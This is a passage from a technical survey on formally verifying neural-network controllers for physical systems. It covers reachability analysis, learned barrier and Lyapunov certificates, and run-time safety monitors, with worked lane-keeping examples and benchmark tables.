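2. Hold the action constant, as the real controller does, and compute a set that contains every state the plant can pass through during the cycle.
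3. Check that this set does not touch the unsafe states.
4. Take the states possible at the end of the cycle as $X_{k+1}$ and repeat.

Computing these sets exactly is intractable for most nonlinear plants, so the program computes a larger set at each step that contains the true one. If none of the larger sets touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for all the cycles the program computed. If one does, the program returns "uncertain", because the overlap may contain only states the system never reaches.

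When the plant model also moves in discrete steps, a network verifier can analyze the whole cycle at once. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats the controller and plant as a single function from the current state to the next. The verifier bounds that function over a box of states, and the resulting box is the input for the next cycle.

### How the error grows

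Suppose a car is $x$ meters from the middle of its lane, and once per second a network sets its sideways velocity $u$. The network has two neurons and computes

$$N(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\text{ReLU}(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

which equals $-x/2$ for every $x$. After one cycle the car is at $x + u = x/2$, so each cycle halves its distance from the middle.

A program that analyzes this loop with intervals starts with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ and finds that $u$ lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. Both intervals are exact, but their sum is $[-1.5, 1.5]$, which is three times too wide. The car could reach 1.5 only if it were at $x = 1$ while the network steered as if it were at $x = -1$.

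| Cycles | True distance from the middle (m), at most | Distance computed with intervals (m), at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 |

If the edge of the lane is 2 m from the middle, the program stops after two cycles without proving the car safe, even though the car never gets more than 1 m from the middle. It fails because it has lost the dependence of $u$ on $x$. A more precise network verifier wouldn't help, since the bounds on $u$ are already exact.

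A cruder bound that keeps this dependence does far better. Suppose the program can establish only that $u$ is always within 0.1 of $-x/2$. If the car is at most $r$ from the middle now, it is at most $r/2 + 0.1$ from the middle after the next cycle. Starting from 1, the bound falls to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and so on toward 0.2. Each cycle still adds 0.1 to the bound, but the error no longer compounds because each cycle also halves the previous bound.

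Boxes also lose the relations among the state variables. If a plant turns a square of states by 45 degrees in each cycle, the smallest upright box around the turned square is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide, and the next cycle turns that whole box. After eight cycles the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the square. This growth is called the wrapping effect. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) blames it for the rapidly compounding errors of tools that simply chained a network analysis to a plant analysis.

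### Sets that keep the dependence

The better tools describe state and action with the same underlying variables, so terms that should cancel do so when the two are added. These tools differ in the kind of dependence they can express.

The tool NNV uses star sets, each of which consists of all points $c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m$ whose coefficients $\alpha_i$ satisfy some linear inequalities. In the lane example the state is $x = \alpha$ with $-1 \le \alpha \le 1$. Splitting at zero, where the neurons switch, gives two stars, and in both the action is $-\alpha/2$. The sum of state and action is therefore exactly $\alpha/2$. To avoid a split, the tool can introduce a new coefficient for the neuron's output and tie it to the others with linear inequalities, which keeps part of the relation. Star sets express only linear dependence, so a curved motion of the plant needs a further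 approximation. The relation between state and action is also lost if the tool passes the plant analysis a separate set of actions with its own coefficients.

A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the remaining error. After ten cycles, it still represents each state variable using a polynomial in the starting state, so it can track nonlinear relations across many cycles. Only the interval behaves like the boxes above. POLAR carries Taylor models through the network as well as the plant. Verisig instead rewrites a sigmoid network as a hybrid system, which is possible because the sigmoid's derivative is a polynomial in the sigmoid itself. It then passes the whole loop to Flow*, a tool for hybrid systems that uses Taylor models.

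CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is a center plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between $-1$ and 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the factors, so the set need not be convex. State and action share factors, as in a star set, but their relation can be curved.

Some tools combine these methods. JuliaReach moves zonotopes through the network and Taylor models through the plant (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). CROWN-Reach bounds the network's output between two linear functions of the state and substitutes these into the plant's Taylor model.

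How far back an analysis tracks the dependence also matters. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes concrete analysis, which goes one step at a time, from symbolic analysis, which treats several steps as one problem. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, combine the two in the tool CLIPPER. It first computes a box for each step, and where a box fails the check, it bounds that state again as a linear function of the starting state. In their own comparison, on discrete-time versions of competition benchmarks, CLIPPER certified six of the eight specifications that hold, and CORA certified five. CORA was faster on a unicycle model, taking 13 seconds to CLIPPER's 79. Akinwande and colleagues suspect that the wrapping effect slowed CLIPPER, because it still reports boxes and the unicycle's turning rotates the set.

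If some runs pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a single convex set containing both groups also contains the obstacle between them, so it can't be used to prove that the runs are safe. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) points out this problem and instead works backward from the obstacle, checking that the system doesn't start in a state that could lead there. The more common remedy is to cut the starting set into pieces and analyze each one separately. Smaller pieces reduce the overestimate, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables cut.

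### What the tools can prove

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for verification tools, with a category for plants controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five entrants in that category: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. The 2026 edition reused the 12 benchmarks and the hardware, and every tool except NNV returned. The table gives the 2026 results. Numbers are proof times in seconds, "violated" means the tool found a run that breaks the specification, and a dash means the tool has no listed result. The table omits the aircraft collision avoidance benchmark, which has discrete time and nine networks.

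| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cart with rotating weight, stay in bounds | 4 | 20 s | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 66 |
| Same cart, reach a goal (two controllers) | 4 | 5 s | 2.4; 4.7 | 5.9; 7.1 | 0.04; 0.04 | 0.1; 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 4.1 | 0.6 | violated | 4.1 |
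| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | undecided | 67 | – | 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | 0.4 s | violated | violated | – | violated |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | violated | violated | – | violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | unclear | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | – | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | undecided | – | – | undecided |
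| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 412 | 135 | – | undecided |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | smaller start only | undecided | – | – |

For attitude control with immrax, Sasaki and colleagues list a violation in their table but describe a proof in the text.

These proofs cover nonlinear systems with up to 12 state variables, and most took seconds. They also showed that some controllers don't work, such as the airplane's. The proofs for the hardest systems depended on splitting. CROWN-Reach cut the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, while CORA needed half a minute. The proofs also required some manual work. The CORA team tuned parameters for every benchmark, and the JuliaReach team chose tolerances and splits for each one.

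The sets of starting states are often tiny. The unicycle starts in a square 5 cm on a side, if the units are meters, with its speed known to within 0.01. In the cruise-control benchmark, the gap ranges from 79 to 100, but each car's speed is known to within 0.2. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only after its team shrank the starting set by a factor of 100 in each of the six uncertain variables. The networks are also small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

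Many short control cycles are harder to verify than a few long ones. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 cycles, compared with 50 for the cruise controller. CORA's proof for the cart-pole covers only starting ranges cut to 40% of their original size, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the analysis more conservative. CORA fails on spacecraft docking because its reachable set explodes, even though simulated dockings look stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this failure to the nonlinear specification. The speed limit rises linearly with distance, but speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares of the state variables.

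Closed-loop analysis can cover the loop as built, but only if the engineer models it that way. immrax models the network as reacting continuously instead of once per cycle, and under that assumption the single pendulum misses its specification. Discretizing the plant can also change the verdict. All four tools proved that the cart with the rotating weight reaches its goal, but Akinwande and colleagues mark these specifications as false in their version, which replaces the continuous motion with one straight-line step per cycle.

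### Training a network to be verifiable

The navigation benchmark has two controllers with the same architecture. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other with a procedure that modeled the uncertainty in each state as a set and updated the weights on whole sets instead of single points. CORA verified the second controller about 180 times faster than the first, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. So part of the difficulty of verification comes from the network, and training can remove that part.

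*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) puts the verifier inside the training loop. The method aims for a controller that is proven safe for the first $K$ steps, and trains it for one step, then two, and so on up to $K$. In phase $k$, it divides the starting set into cells, and for each cell the verifier computes a box that bounds the states reachable from it after $k$ steps. The amount by which a box overlaps the unsafe states becomes a penalty in the training objective. The verifier's bounds are differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the controller's weights to shrink or move the box.

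An adjustment for step 30 can invalidate the proof for step 12. Wu and colleagues therefore keep a list of the cells that came close to danger at earlier steps and penalize those too. To save memory, they differentiate starting from the box computed for an intermediate step rather than through all $k$ steps. If some cells still fail at the end, they train additional controllers for them, and the system picks its controller according to where it starts.

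On a lane-following task, Wu and colleagues verified every starting state for 80 steps, while none of five other safe-learning methods exceeded 8. The gap is smaller than it appears, because one of those methods was verified for the full 80 steps on 99.8% of the starting region and failed only on the rest. The verified controller also earned a lower average reward, 214 against 383 for the best competitor, though on the other tasks the reduction was small or nil. Wu and colleagues verified 50 steps for a car among moving obstacles and for a drone in two dimensions, where the best alternatives reached between 8 and 14. For a drone in three dimensions, which has 12 state variables, they verified 15 steps against 4.

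*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026) penalizes the growth of the certified reachable sets directly in the training objective and gradually increases both the horizon and the size of the perturbations. It applies this method to continuous-time controllers and to networks that model the plant.

### A network in place of the plant

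Wu and colleagues also used a network for the plant. They approximated the equations of the cars and drones with ReLU networks, which turns the whole loop into one deep network that an ordinary network verifier can process. Their proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and a real car that deviates slightly from it could still leave the verified boxes.

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, show how to close this gap for a plant with known equations $x' = f(x)$. They train a network $N$ to imitate $f$ and then prove a bound $\epsilon$ on its error over the whole region of interest:

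$$\|f(x) - N(x)\| \le \epsilon$$

The abstraction is the system $x' = N(x) + d$, where the disturbance $d$ can take any value of size at most $\epsilon$. Along any run of the true plant, the rate of change differs from $N(x)$ by at most $\epsilon$, so some permitted disturbance produces that run. If the abstraction is safe, the plant is therefore safe too. The abstraction can be unsafe even when the plant is safe, because the disturbance also allows runs that the plant doesn't have.

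To find $N$, a learner fits the network to sample points, and a solver for arithmetic formulas searches for a state where the error exceeds $\epsilon$. If the solver finds one, the learner adds that state to the samples and refits the network. The finished ReLU network divides the state space into regions with affine dynamics, which SpaceEx, an established tool for linear hybrid systems, can analyze. A uniform grid would need far more regions. Abate and colleagues report results comparable to those of Flow* on standard models. Their method also works on models that Flow* can't handle, with equations such as $x' = \sqrt{x}$, whose right-hand side becomes infinitely steep at zero.

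### From a fixed horizon to all time

The main objection to reachability analysis is that it covers only a limited time. The cruise-control proofs, for example, cover five seconds. Daggitt and colleagues write that performance degrades rapidly as the time horizon grows, and that these methods could not prove their car in the crosswind safe forever. Wu and colleagues concede that their guarantee is clearly weaker than one based on invariance, but they consider invariance extremely hard to achieve beyond the simplest dynamics.

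The same computation can also cover unlimited time. If the set $X_k$ lies entirely inside an earlier set $X_j$, the program has already computed the future of every state in $X_k$. After cycle $k$ the system can only go where it could go after cycle $j$, and this repeats without end. The union of $X_0$ to $X_{k-1}$ is therefore a loop invariant, which the program found without help. For this to work, the state has to include everything that affects the future, such as a stored sensor reading or the position of a moving obstacle.

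In the lane example, one cycle is enough. With the bound that keeps $u$ within 0.1 of $-x/2$, the interval $[-1, 1]$ leads to $[-0.6, 0.6]$. Because the new interval lies inside the old one and the car moves in a straight line during each cycle, the car stays within 1 m of the middle forever. This argument doesn't work with plain intervals because the sets only grow.

The argument succeeds when the controller pulls states together faster than disturbances and approximation errors enlarge the computed sets. A larger starting set can make the proof easier. If the car starts within 0.15 m of the middle, the next bounds are 0.175 and 0.1875 m, and they keep rising toward 0.2 m, so no set ever falls inside an earlier one. If the car starts within 0.25 m, the next bound is 0.225 m, and the proof is complete because the new set lies inside the starting set.

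The requirement that a later reachable set fit inside an earlier one fails for a system that doesn't return to its earlier states. A robot crossing a room, for example, need not return to where it was. The competition's cruise-control model records the positions of both cars, which keep increasing while they drive, so no later set can fit inside an earlier one. To meet the requirement, someone has to rewrite the model in terms of the gap between the cars, and even then the controller must settle at a steady following distance.

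*Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) tests a box of states for invariance directly. It uses bounds on the network and the plant to check that the motion doesn't point outward anywhere on the box's faces. From one such box it computes a nested family of smaller ones, and all runs that start in the first box converge to the last. But a box of gaps and closing speeds can't pass this test unless the closing speed is always zero. On the face with the smallest gap, any positive closing speed shrinks the gap, and on the face with the largest gap, any negative one widens it. An engineer can look for better coordinates, or go back to comparing $X_k$ with $X_j$, which allows the system to leave the box for a few cycles as long as it returns.

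A network can also be trained to make a region invariant. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a controller for an object whose acceleration the network sets directly. After 625 training iterations, the controller provably kept every state that started in a given non-convex region inside that region. The region was a union of two convex pieces that could each be made invariant. Not every region can be made invariant, and it is unclear how to construct one that can for learned or general dynamics.

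## The case for learning a safety certificate

Training can also search for the invariant region, so nobody has to specify it in advance. A function of the state can describe the region, with positive values inside and negative values outside. If this function, called a certificate, satisfies certain conditions from control theory, it proves the system safe for all time. Each condition concerns only a single state and what happens next, so checking it doesn't require a chain of reachable sets, along which errors could build up.

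The theorems behind these conditions hold for any function that meets them, so a neural network can serve as the certificate. Finding a certificate used to require insight or a restricted class of systems. The classical automatic method, sum-of-squares programming, generally works only if the plant and the certificate are polynomials. Even then, someone has to choose suitable monomials, as Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues note in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025). A neural network can be trained as a certificate for other plants, and the controller can be trained at the same time.

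### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

Let $g(x)$ be the state one control cycle after $x$ in a discrete-time model, and let $x' = f(x)$ be the motion in a continuous-time model, in both cases with the controller in place. A barrier certificate is a function $h$ that meets three conditions:

1. $h(x) \ge 0$ in every starting state.
2. $h(x) < 0$ in every unsafe state.
3. No run can go from $h \ge 0$ to $h < 0$.

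In discrete time the third condition is

$$h(x) \ge 0 \ \to\ h(g(x)) \ge 0$$

In continuous time the usual version is

$$h(x) \ge 0 \ \to\ \nabla h(x) \cdot f(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

for some constant $\alpha > 0$. The product on the left is the rate at which $h$ changes along the motion. Deep inside the region $h$ may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero toward the boundary. If a run starts with $h$ strictly positive, $h$ is still at least $h(x_0)e^{-\alpha t}$ after time $t$, so the run never reaches the boundary.

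These are the three obligations for a loop invariant, with $h \ge 0$ as the invariant. The function $2Bp - w^2$ from the car-following example is a barrier certificate for a car that brakes fully.

A Lyapunov function $V$ proves that the system settles at a target state $x^*$, such as a drone hovering in place. It is zero at $x^*$ and positive everywhere else, and it shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per step, or at a corresponding rate in continuous time:

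$$V(g(x)) \le (1 - \kappa)\,V(x) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x) \le -\kappa\, V(x)$$

Engineers often compare $V$ to energy that drains away. If the condition holds wherever $V < \rho$, and no run leaves the domain on which $V$ was checked, every run that starts with $V < \rho$ stays in that region and converges to $x^*$. The set of all states from which runs converge to $x^*$ is the region of attraction, and the region where $V < \rho$ is a proven part of it. If this part contains no unsafe states, the Lyapunov function also proves safety.

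Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept only boxes as input regions, but the set $V < \rho$ is usually curved. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* therefore includes the set in the condition to be verified. The verifier must prove that, for every $x$ in a surrounding box, either $V(x) \ge \rho$, or $V$ decreases by enough and the next state is still in the box. In continuous time, it must also prove that the motion doesn't point out of the box wherever the set touches a face.

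### Learning from counterexamples

Training uses only finitely many states, but the conditions must hold at every state. The standard remedy is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, the same kind of loop that Abate and colleagues used to fit neural abstractions. Here, training penalizes the controller and the certificate at every sampled state where a condition fails. The verifier then searches for another violating state, and any it finds is added to the training data for the next round. If the verifier proves that none exists, the certificate is valid.

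*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier works on numerous and diverse problems, even though the combination seems odd. However, the loop between the learner and the verifier is not guaranteed to end.

The car in the lane example from the previous section is simple enough to go through the loop by hand. It is now $x$ meters to the right of the middle, and its controller has a third neuron:

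$$N(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\text{ReLU}(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{ReLU}(-x) - 3.5\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

The next position is $x + N(x)$, which for $x \le 1$ is $x/2$, as before. Further to the right the third neuron steers hard to the left, and the next position is $3.5 - 3x$. The car starts within 2 m of the middle, and positions 3 m or more from the middle are unsafe. The certificate is a network with two neurons and two weights to learn:

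$$h(x) = 2 - a\,\text{ReLU}(x) - b\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

Suppose the first round of training uses the positions $-2$, $-1$, 0, 1 and 1.5 and gives $a = b = 1$, so $h(x) = 2 - |x|$. From these positions the car moves to $-1$, $-0.5$, 0, 0.5 and $-1$, where $h$ is positive. The first two conditions also hold. But the verifier returns the counterexample $x = 2$, from which the car moves to $-2.5$, where $h = -0.5$. The car also moves to a position where $h$ is negative from every other starting position beyond about 1.83 m on the right, and none of the samples fell in that range.

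With $x = 2$ in the training data, $h(-2.5)$ must not be negative, so $b$ can be at most 0.8. $h(-3)$ must be negative because $-3$ is unsafe, so $b$ must exceed 2/3. If training settles on $b = 0.7$, then $h \ge 0$ from $-2.86$ to 2. The car moves from positions between $-2.86$ and 1 to positions between $-1.43$ and 0.5, and from positions between 1 and 2 to positions between $-2.5$ and 0.5. All of these lie inside the region, so the third condition holds everywhere. The car moves in a straight line during each second, so it is also safe between decisions, for a drive of any length.

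Joint training can adjust either network, so it could have changed the controller instead of the certificate. With a weight of 3 on the third neuron, the car at $x = 2$ moves only to $-2$, and the original certificate $2 - |x|$ is valid.

### Why the gradient causes trouble

In discrete time, $V(g(x))$ is the certificate applied to the output of the plant and controller. The expression $V(x) - V(g(x))$ is a chain of ordinary operations, and α,β-CROWN bounds it as it would a deeper network.

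The continuous-time condition is harder because it contains the certificate's gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of a network is a product of each layer's weight matrix and activation slopes. The slope of a ReLU jumps between 0 and 1, and the slope of a tanh neuron varies with its input. The verifier must multiply this gradient by the plant's rate of change, which also varies with the state. When $V$ is quadratic and the plant is polynomial, the result is a polynomial in the state and the action, which Mosaic could in principle check for a ReLU controller.

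Vertovec and colleagues bound such products with a technique called McCormick relaxation. If $u$ is at least $\underline{u}$ and $v$ is at least $\underline{v}$, then $(u - \underline{u})(v - \underline{v})$ can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

$$uv \ \ge\ \underline{v}\,u + \underline{u}\,v - \underline{u}\,\underline{v}$$

The right side is linear in $u$ and $v$, so a verifier can propagate it. The bound is loose when both factors are far from their minimums, and each layer introduces this looseness again, so the verifier has to split the state space into small pieces.

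Near the target state, verification may fail even when the region is split into small pieces. Suppose the motion is $x' = -x$, with $V = x^2$ and $\kappa = 1$. The condition is then $-2x^2 \le -x^2$, which is true for every $x$. A verifier that separately bounds the gradient $2x$, the motion $-x$ and $V$ over an interval from $a$ to $b$, with both positive, can show only that the left side is at most $-2a^2$ and the right side is at least $-b^2$. It therefore succeeds only if $b \le \sqrt{2}\,a$. The intervals must get smaller closer to zero, and no finite number of them can cover all the positive states near zero.

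*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) leaves out a small set around the target, partly because the learned $V$ need not be exactly zero at the target and some real violations near it are unavoidable. The proof then shows that every run from the larger region enters the small set in finite time and stays there.

### From SMT solvers to bound propagation

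Early work, such as *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019), checked certificates with SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution. An SMT solver reasons about the exact formula, which includes every neuron, so it slows down as the network grows. As late as 2024, Teuber and colleagues wrote that nobody had scaled the continuous-time check beyond simple linear controllers. Two papers from 2025 scaled it much further by replacing exact reasoning with linear bounds and splitting.

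Vertovec and colleagues verified barrier functions with tanh neurons on six benchmarks and, where they could, ran the SMT solver dReal on the same trained networks. For networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, their method took 1.7 seconds on one benchmark and 5.8 seconds on another, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal timed out on two other benchmarks. The network for one of these had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, and their method verified it in 145 seconds. The hardest benchmark required about three million regions and 36 minutes on a computer with an old consumer graphics card.

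For plants with a control input, the certificate is a control barrier function $h$, which has to meet a weaker condition. It requires only that some permitted action keeps $h$ from falling too fast. Proving this shows that a safe action exists in every state of the region, but something else must ensure that the controller takes it.

Li and colleagues trained a controller together with its Lyapunov function in continuous time. They found that the counterexample loop fails from a poor starting point, because new counterexamples accumulate faster than training removes them. So they added an earlier stage based on a theorem by Zubov. For each state, one adds up the system's distance from the target over the entire future run. The total is finite if the run converges fast enough and infinite if it never converges. Applying tanh to the total gives a function that is below 1 inside the region of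 attraction and equal to 1 outside.

This function provides training values and indicates where to sample. Li and colleagues sample some states inside the current estimate of the region and others where the function is close to 1. Uniform samples would be nearly useless on their cart-pole system, where the region they found fills less than 1% of the training box. They also enlarge the box during training to include the farthest states that converging runs visit. The counterexample loop then removes the remaining violations. Their regions of attraction were 5 to 150,000 times larger by volume than those of earlier methods. On the systems they could verify, α,β-CROWN with their extensions for gradients was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal.

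### Training on the verifier's bounds

A certificate with no counterexamples can still be hard to verify, because a condition may hold by such a small margin that the verifier needs very many splits. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains on boxes of states. For each box, the verifier computes an upper bound on the violation, and training pushes that bound below zero. If a box still fails, the method splits it in two along the dimension that helps most. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, the training set grew from 46,336 boxes to 29 million.

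The penalty alone would have a useless solution, in which $V$ is at least $\rho$ almost everywhere and the condition holds because the region $V < \rho$ has nearly vanished. Shi and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards a larger region.

The table compares Shi and colleagues' verification times with those of the previous best method, which Yang, Dai and colleagues published in 2024. Both groups used α,β-CROWN, and Shi and colleagues also gave it the boxes from training as a starting point. The last column divides the size of their verified region by the volume of the box they searched.

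| System | State variables | Certificate | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Share of box verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | network | 33 s | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Path tracking, large steering limit | 2 | network | 39 s | 3.0 s | 58% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | quadratic | – | 2.7 s | 8% |
| Vertical take-off drone | 6 | quadratic | – | 16 s | 0.9% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | quadratic | 1.1 h | 49 s | 1% |
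| Planar quadrotor, estimated state | 8 | quadratic | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 0.1% |

In the last row, the controller receives an estimate of the state, which a second network computes from four lidar readings. The four estimation errors count as state variables, so the proof covers the estimator as well.

These systems are small, and their controllers have eight neurons per hidden layer. Only the two-variable systems in the table have a neural certificate. The rest use a quadratic function with learned coefficients, which is much closer to what control engineers would write by hand. On both quadrotor versions, verification was faster but training took longer. The total time rose from 1.2 hours to 1.5 with a known state, but fell from 9 hours to 2.8 with an estimated one. For the pendulum and path-tracking systems in the table, training was faster too, and the totals fell from 8.9 minutes to 1.7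 and from 13.1 minutes to 3.4. The proofs apply to discrete-time models with steps of 0.05 or 0.01 seconds, so they don't cover the continuous motion between steps. Shi and colleagues say their work, like earlier work on Lyapunov stability, is limited to low-dimensional systems.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) fully combines learning and checking. Its training loss is computed from sets that enclose the network's possible values and the boundary where the certificate is zero. A loss of exactly zero proves that the certificate is valid, so training stops without a separate verification step. The method uses the CORA toolbox, and the experiments repeat each training run with ten random initializations because success can depend on the initial weights.

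### Is an opaque certificate a proof?

Daggitt and colleagues grant that certificates give guarantees over an infinite time horizon, but object that the central part of the safety argument is "entirely sub-symbolic" and itself unverified. For example, nobody can read a stopping distance from a barrier function made of several hundred tanh neurons.

Some published certificates are indeed unverified. Shi and colleagues list several methods that checked only sampled states and gave no formal guarantee, including *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Dawson and colleagues, 2022) and *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (Min and colleagues, 2023). *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (Jin and colleagues, 2020) considered verification in theory, but it assumed a bound on how fast the functions can change and never computed one. In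 the lane example, the first round of training produced a certificate of this kind, $2 - |x|$, which passed on every sample but was wrong.

The charge does not apply to methods that complete the check. Chang and colleagues completed it with an SMT solver, Vertovec and colleagues with linear bounds, and Yang, Shi and Li and their colleagues with α,β-CROWN. In the set-based method, reaching zero loss completes the check. These methods often use gradient descent to search for violations during training because it takes little compute. A search that finds none does not prove that none exist, so the guarantee comes from the sound verifier that runs afterward.

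Once a sound verifier has established that the conditions hold, the certificate is a proof, whatever its form. A reviewer doesn't have to understand $h$, just as one can check a solution to an equation without knowing how anyone found it. The reviewer does have to understand the plant model, the sets of starting and unsafe states, and the conditions, but these are all symbolic. Daggitt and colleagues also rely on a network verifier for their own controllers, and their theorem provers accept its result without checking it.

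Opacity has practical drawbacks, though. The proof about the cruise controller's envelope holds for any braking power $B$ and any cycle length $T$, because these are symbols in the formulas. Shi and colleagues' quadrotor certificate is for a drone with a mass of 0.486 and an arm length of 0.25. A different drone or a retrained controller needs a new check and possibly a new certificate, whereas an envelope's proof still holds when the network changes.

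A failed check of a learned certificate is also hard to interpret. A violation of $2Bp \ge w^2$ after one cycle means that the car can no longer stop in time, but a violation of a learned certificate may mean that the controller is unsafe or only that the certificate has the wrong shape, as with the car at $x = 2$. Shi and colleagues suggest training further in that case, and acknowledge that verification may still fail when a system has too many dimensions.

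## The case for checking the network's actions at run time

The approaches so far require analyzing the network before it controls anything, which becomes harder as the network or the plant grows. Software can instead check each action just before the plant receives it. The cruise controller's monitor $M$ is a formula about the gap, the closing speed and the new acceleration. Evaluating it takes the same small amount of arithmetic however many neurons the network has, and doesn't require analyzing the network or having access to its weights.

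Checking at run time also removes VerSAILLE's requirement that the network take the model's variables as inputs. The network can work from camera images while the monitor gets the gap and closing speed from a radar. The network can also keep learning while it drives, since the safety argument doesn't depend on its weights.

### One checked cycle

Each control cycle has three steps:

1. The sensors report the state, and the network proposes an action.
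2. The monitor inserts the measured values and the proposed action into $M$.
3. If $M$ is true, the plant receives the proposed action. If $M$ is false, a fallback controller supplies an action that the envelope's proof covers.

In the earlier state, the gap is 5 m, the closing speed is 25 m/s, full braking is 100 m/s² and the cycle is 0.1 s. If the network proposes braking at 20 m/s², $M$ is false, so the car brakes at 100 m/s² instead.

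The safety proof is the same induction as for VerSAILLE, except for one step. In each cycle, the software checks whether the current action satisfies $M$ and, if it doesn't, replaces it with one that does, so the proof doesn't need a verifier's result about all states in $J$.

Mitsch and Platzer use a water tank to show why the simpler check of watching the safety condition itself fails. At least once every $\epsilon$ seconds, a controller sets the flow $f$ into a tank with water level $x$ and maximum level $m$. An alarm for $x > m$ comes after the tank has overflowed. An alarm for a broken invariant is also too late, because the proof doesn't cover states outside the invariant. Their monitor requires $f \le (m - x)/\epsilon$, so it rejects a bad flow before it takes effect.

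Deriving a monitor can take a lot of computation, but this happens before deployment and leaves only arithmetic for run time. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* points out that it isn't obvious how to execute the monitor's formulas, because they contain real numbers, which computers round. The VeriPhy tool chain handles this by generating monitor code with provably correct machine arithmetic.

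### From Simplex to shields

Engineers paired trusted and untrusted controllers long before the untrusted one was a neural network. Crenshaw (2008) summarizes Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which describes the Simplex architecture. Simplex switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one, so the system keeps the safety of the first while gaining the features of the second. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while it was running.

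A classical Simplex system switches to the safe controller when the plant approaches an unsafe region, and engineers have to design the switching rule for each system. One option, described in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), is to compute the plant's reachable states during operation, within the computing time the cycle allows. A controller monitor replaces the custom switching rule with a formula that comes with a proof.

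Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used such monitors to make learning safe. A reinforcement learning agent tries actions and adjusts its behavior according to the rewards, so it normally has to crash to learn that crashing is bad. Their method, justified speculative control, lets the agent choose only among actions that pass the controller monitor. They prove that every state the agent visits is safe, both during and after training, whatever learning algorithm it uses. The theorem assumes that the plant behaves as modeled and that the agent observes the full state. Their algorithm also needs at least one action to pass the monitor in every state.

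They tested the method on a simulated cruise controller that could brake, accelerate or keep its relative speed. After training, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those in which even full braking would end in a crash. The table gives the number of starting states with each outcome.

| Training steps | Method | Crash | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
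| 1,000 | ordinary learning | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 1,000 | monitored learning | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 100,000 | ordinary learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 100,000 | monitored learning | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |

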